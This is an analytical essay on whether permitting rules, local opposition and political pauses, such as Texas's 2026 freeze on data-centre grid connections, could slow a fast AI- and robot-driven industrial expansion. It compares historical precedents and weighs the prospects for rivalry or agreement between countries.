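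The Second World War is good evidence that a frightened democracy will put production ahead of almost everything else. It is weaker evidence about how fast a whole economy can grow, because US real GDP never rose by more than about 19% in a year. Labour was scarce and factories had early production problems, which robots might have solved. Ford, for example, began building its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941 but did not reach its target of a plane an hour until 1944.

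Germany's first terminal for importing liquefied natural gas is a better test of modern permitting. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany needed to replace Russian pipeline gas before winter. Workers began the jetty at Wilhelmshaven in May 2022, and the terminal opened on 17 December. A special law, passed within weeks, let officials skip the environmental impact assessment for floating terminals. It also shortened the period for public objections and sent legal challenges straight to the country's highest administrative court.

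Some of that speed came from hiring an existing ship to turn the liquid back into gas, so the builders needed only a jetty and a pipeline. Before the war, the energy company Uniper had dropped an earlier plan for a terminal there because too few customers wanted to book capacity, so permits hadn't been the main obstacle then.

The emergency had a wider effect on wind power. In 2022 Germany declared renewable energy to be in the overriding public interest and required its states to set aside more land for turbines. Approvals of onshore wind power then rose from a little over four gigawatts in 2022 to about fourteen in 2024, doubling roughly every 14 months. This shows that a democracy with a reputation for paperwork can expand its approval capacity at nearly the speed a robot economy would need. However, approvals started from a low level, and keeping up that pace for ten doublings would be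 much harder than for two. The approved turbines will also take years to build.

### Special economic zones

A government can also loosen its rules in just one place. China did this in 1980, when it made Shenzhen, beside Hong Kong, a special economic zone. The zone could accept foreign-owned factories and tax them less, and employers there could hire workers on contracts that allowed dismissal. Later the zone began leasing state land to private developers.

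By China's official figures, Shenzhen's economy grew by an average of about 20.7% a year from 1980 to 2019, doubling every 3.7 years. It could draw on a huge supply of migrant workers and foreign machinery, so it is one of the closest precedents for a place where labour was plentiful and permission was easy to get. Its average growth was still below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. An automated economy could grow faster, because robots wouldn't need the homes and training that migrants did.

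The first zones succeeded, and in 1984, four years after they opened, China opened 14 more coastal cities to foreign investors. Shulman expects strict countries to loosen their rules in a similar way when they see a permissive one prosper, although in China the same national government controlled both the strict and the permissive areas.

Many zones elsewhere have attracted little industry, often because they lacked reliable power or good transport. Governments can also withdraw a zone's permission. Honduras passed a law in 2013 that let investors set up largely self-governing zones, and a new Congress repealed it in 2022. An investor might accept that risk for a factory that pays for itself in a year or two, but would be more cautious if they had to build the port and the power station first.

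### Technologies that many countries restricted

Human reproductive cloning is the clearest case of restraint. Since scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries have banned cloning people, and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. The United States has no federal ban, and the United Nations declaration against cloning in 2005 wasn't binding, so the restraint didn't depend on a universal treaty.

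The ban on human cloning held mainly because few people wanted to break it. Cloning a person would be dangerous for the child and offer no military advantage, and most people who want children have other options. The ban is therefore weak evidence about whether restrictions would hold on a technology that could make a country several times richer than its neighbours.

Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%, despite its economic value. Italy shut its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany closed its last three in 2023. Regulation and public fear explain only part of the decline, because high construction costs and cheap gas also discouraged new plants.

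Not every country refused nuclear power, though. France built most of its reactors in about 15 years after the 1973 oil crisis, and China is now building more than any other country. Countries that refuse nuclear power also don't face the penalty that Binder expects for those that refuse automated industry. Italy and Germany could burn gas or import electricity, so their refusal raised costs without leaving them far behind France. A country that refused automated industry would have no such substitute.

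The comparison suggests that competition discourages refusal only when refusing means a large loss, and a county rarely loses much by turning down a single power station.

### Data centres before Texas

More recently, local opposition has blocked or changed plans for data centres in the United States, where AI is already valuable and local governments have a lot of power. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre. Its developer kept the same site, which lay just outside the city, and switched to a cooling system that needed much less water. That same month, St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. In October Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another nearby.

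These refusals affected where and how firms planned to build more than they affected whether firms built. That supports Binder's claim about neighbours, at least while most neighbours are still willing to allow building.

The federal government has tried to speed up approvals. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to simplify environmental reviews for large data centres and offer federal land for building them. A law passed that month also lets developers pay 125% of the cost of an environmental review in return for a deadline, which is one year for a full impact statement. Neither measure requires states or counties to approve projects on land they control.

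### The Texas pause

Until 2026, Texas was the kind of permissive place that Binder's argument relies on. It had plentiful energy, cheap land and a pro-business government, according to *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (The Korea Times, 2026). *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a CNN figure that about a quarter of America's planned AI infrastructure was due to go there.

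On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican seeking re-election, ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to connect to Texas's main grid. He told regulators to approve no more connections until the audit was finished. Requests for new connections had reached 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Foley's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is more than five times the grid's record demand.

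The order was narrower than a ban on construction. Existing data centres could keep operating, and projects outside the main grid followed a different process, according to Bavto's *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that ERCOT, which runs the grid, could also keep processing applications during the audit. But the order set no deadline, and Akin Gump's *Texas Pauses Data Center Interconnections Pending Statewide Audit* (2026) quotes Abbott as saying any project that failed to comply "must be denied" a connection.

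A week after the order, Patel (2026) reported in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* that a growing group of operators had accepted Abbott's terms, including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara.

Abbott extended the pause on 21 September by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that he also wanted data centres to pay for all the grid equipment they needed, and planned to ask lawmakers to phase out some of their tax breaks. When campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through, the agency shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

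Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a longer pause. The environmental agency went back to normal on 16 November, eight weeks after Abbott's letter. By then, ERCOT had collected answers from 93% of 465 projects but hadn't finished the audit. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) reports that within days the agency approved 2.9 gigawatts of gas plants to power data centres, including 35 mobile generators for SpaceX, and describes developers racing to get permits before new rules arrive.

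The pause on grid connections lasted longer. Utility Dive reported that ERCOT had to complete the audit before approvals could resume. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that on 3 December ERCOT still planned to finish the audit a week later and present its findings on 17 December. The pause therefore lasted at least four months. If a similar pause covered all investment in an economy growing at 0.79 a year, the economy would end up about a quarter smaller than without the pause.

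### Whether projects left Texas

The clearest response to Texas's freeze on new data centres was to build off the grid while staying in the state. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, finds that the projects going ahead mostly have a customer and their own power supply, such as the plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft without a grid connection. According to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026), Elon Musk said after the election that data centres in space looked like an attractive alternative, but SpaceX still took its Texas permit.

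The 474 gigawatts are a poor measure of what the pause held up. The chair of the state's utility commission had said in June that much of that demand would never arrive. Some developers had filed several requests for the same project, and a 2025 law now makes them disclose duplicates.

A longer pause may follow. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and says she will block new approvals until lawmakers pass protections on water, electricity bills and local consent. She doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. The same article describes a bill with majority backing in the state senate that would take effect on 1 September 2027. A pause lasting until then would run for a little over seven months.

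In that time, an economy growing at 0.79 a year would expand by more than 60%. The legislative calendar could matter even more, because the legislature normally meets for only 140 days every two years. If lawmakers failed to agree in the spring, they would not meet again until 2029 unless the governor called them back.

Texas, the permissive neighbour, became stricter because so many projects had arrived, which weakens the competition argument. But its halt on environmental permits lasted only eight weeks, and firms that could supply their own electricity kept building. So far this looks much more like a delay with new conditions than a refusal.

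### Whether faster change would bring more resistance

According to Dorrell, Cowen expects opposition to grow as AI changes the world, and calls the coming dispute "a massive fight" whose outcome he can't predict. Opposition has already begun. American dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries, but won only protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in scripts after striking for nearly five months, and Senator Josh Hawley has called for a ban on driverless cars and trucks.

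The Texas election fits this pattern. Opposition to data centres grew all year among both Democrats and Republicans, and even a pro-business governor turned against new connections. Musk supported Abbott, but their side still lost. This is some evidence against Besiroglu's suggestion that the owners of AI might gain a large say in regulation, although one election about many issues can't settle the question.

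Whether places loosen their rules depends largely on what residents get in return. The OpenAI campus in Abilene, Texas, should bring the city about $30 million a year, according to OpenAI's partner Oracle. That is about $230 for each of the city's roughly 130,000 residents. Kern reports that the city's sales tax revenue has also risen sharply, but rents have risen by nearly 50%. Estimates of the number of permanent jobs range from about 100 to 1,000.

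If residents received even a small part of Shulman's hundredfold rise in income, many who now object to a data centre even when offered $200 a year might accept a robot factory. Shulman also expects AI to help governments adjust by advising voters and politicians and handling paperwork. But somebody has to promise residents a share of the profits before the factories exist, and those who have just lost their jobs may not trust that promise.

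Binder argues that governments have stayed accountable partly because they have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers funded by oil money can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. If he is right, public resistance might be strongest in the first few years and count for less later, when the state no longer depends on the people who object.

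### Whether authoritarian states would have an advantage

In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. Such a state could develop AGI after its rivals and still build factories faster than they do.

Authoritarian governments have a clear advantage in large projects. China moved more than a million people to build the Three Gorges Dam, while an American state would struggle to move a few hundred for a power line. An authoritarian government can also approve thousands of sites with one order, and it doesn't have to win an election in the middle of the boom, as Abbott did.

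But authoritarian governments can also block an industry more thoroughly. China's ban on bitcoin mining covered the whole country within weeks. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, China suspended approvals of new nuclear plants for more than a year. Its rulers might be especially wary of letting private firms own millions of robots, because a large enough robot workforce would be a rival source of power.

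Local opposition also exists in China. In 2007 thousands of people in the city of Xiamen marched against a planned chemical plant. The protest delayed the plant by a few years and led the authorities to move it to a less crowded part of the same province.

An authoritarian state that wanted growth would probably build faster than a democracy that also wanted it. The lead might not last, because democracies have suspended their rules when they felt threatened, as the United States did in the 1940s. A rival that doubled its arms industry every year would give them a strong reason to do so again. But they would lose some time arguing first, and a year's delay would leave a democracy's arms industry half the size of that of a rival that started equal and didn't wait.

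### Rivalry or agreement

Official policy has so far favoured rivalry more than cooperation. The Trump administration treats data centres as a national priority, and its AI plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. The United States and China both subsidise their chip industries, and the United States restricts what China can buy. Shulman sees these measures as early signs of the fear that makes agreement difficult.

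Some people building AI say they would prefer to go more slowly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a somewhat slower pace would be better for society. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said competition with China made slowing down difficult, because an agreement between the two countries would be very hard to enforce. He thought that if China couldn't buy advanced chips, the two companies could probably settle the matter between themselves. Both men run firms that profit from going fast, so their stated preference is weaker evidence than a signed agreement would be.

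Political will could change quickly. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a pause would have much more momentum once AI had plainly shown spectacular abilities, and he worries that an early voluntary pause could use up that opportunity. A bad accident might also add momentum for a pause.

An agreement to limit factories would also be easier to check than one to limit software. Steelworks and power stations show up in satellite images, and a country can't double its industry in secret. The closest precedent may be the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan and two other powers limited their battleships. Like factories, battleships were expensive and hard to hide. The treaty lasted until Japan pulled out at the end of 1936.

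Fourteen years would be a long time in an economy that could otherwise double every year. But the naval powers were limiting one kind of weapon without limiting economic growth. A limit on industry would require each government to give up wealth as well as arms, and to trust its rivals to keep doing the same. That makes a lasting worldwide refusal unlikely. Shorter pauses by single countries or states look much more likely, and so do agreements that ban particular uses of robots, such as building certain weapons, but let the number of factories keep growing.
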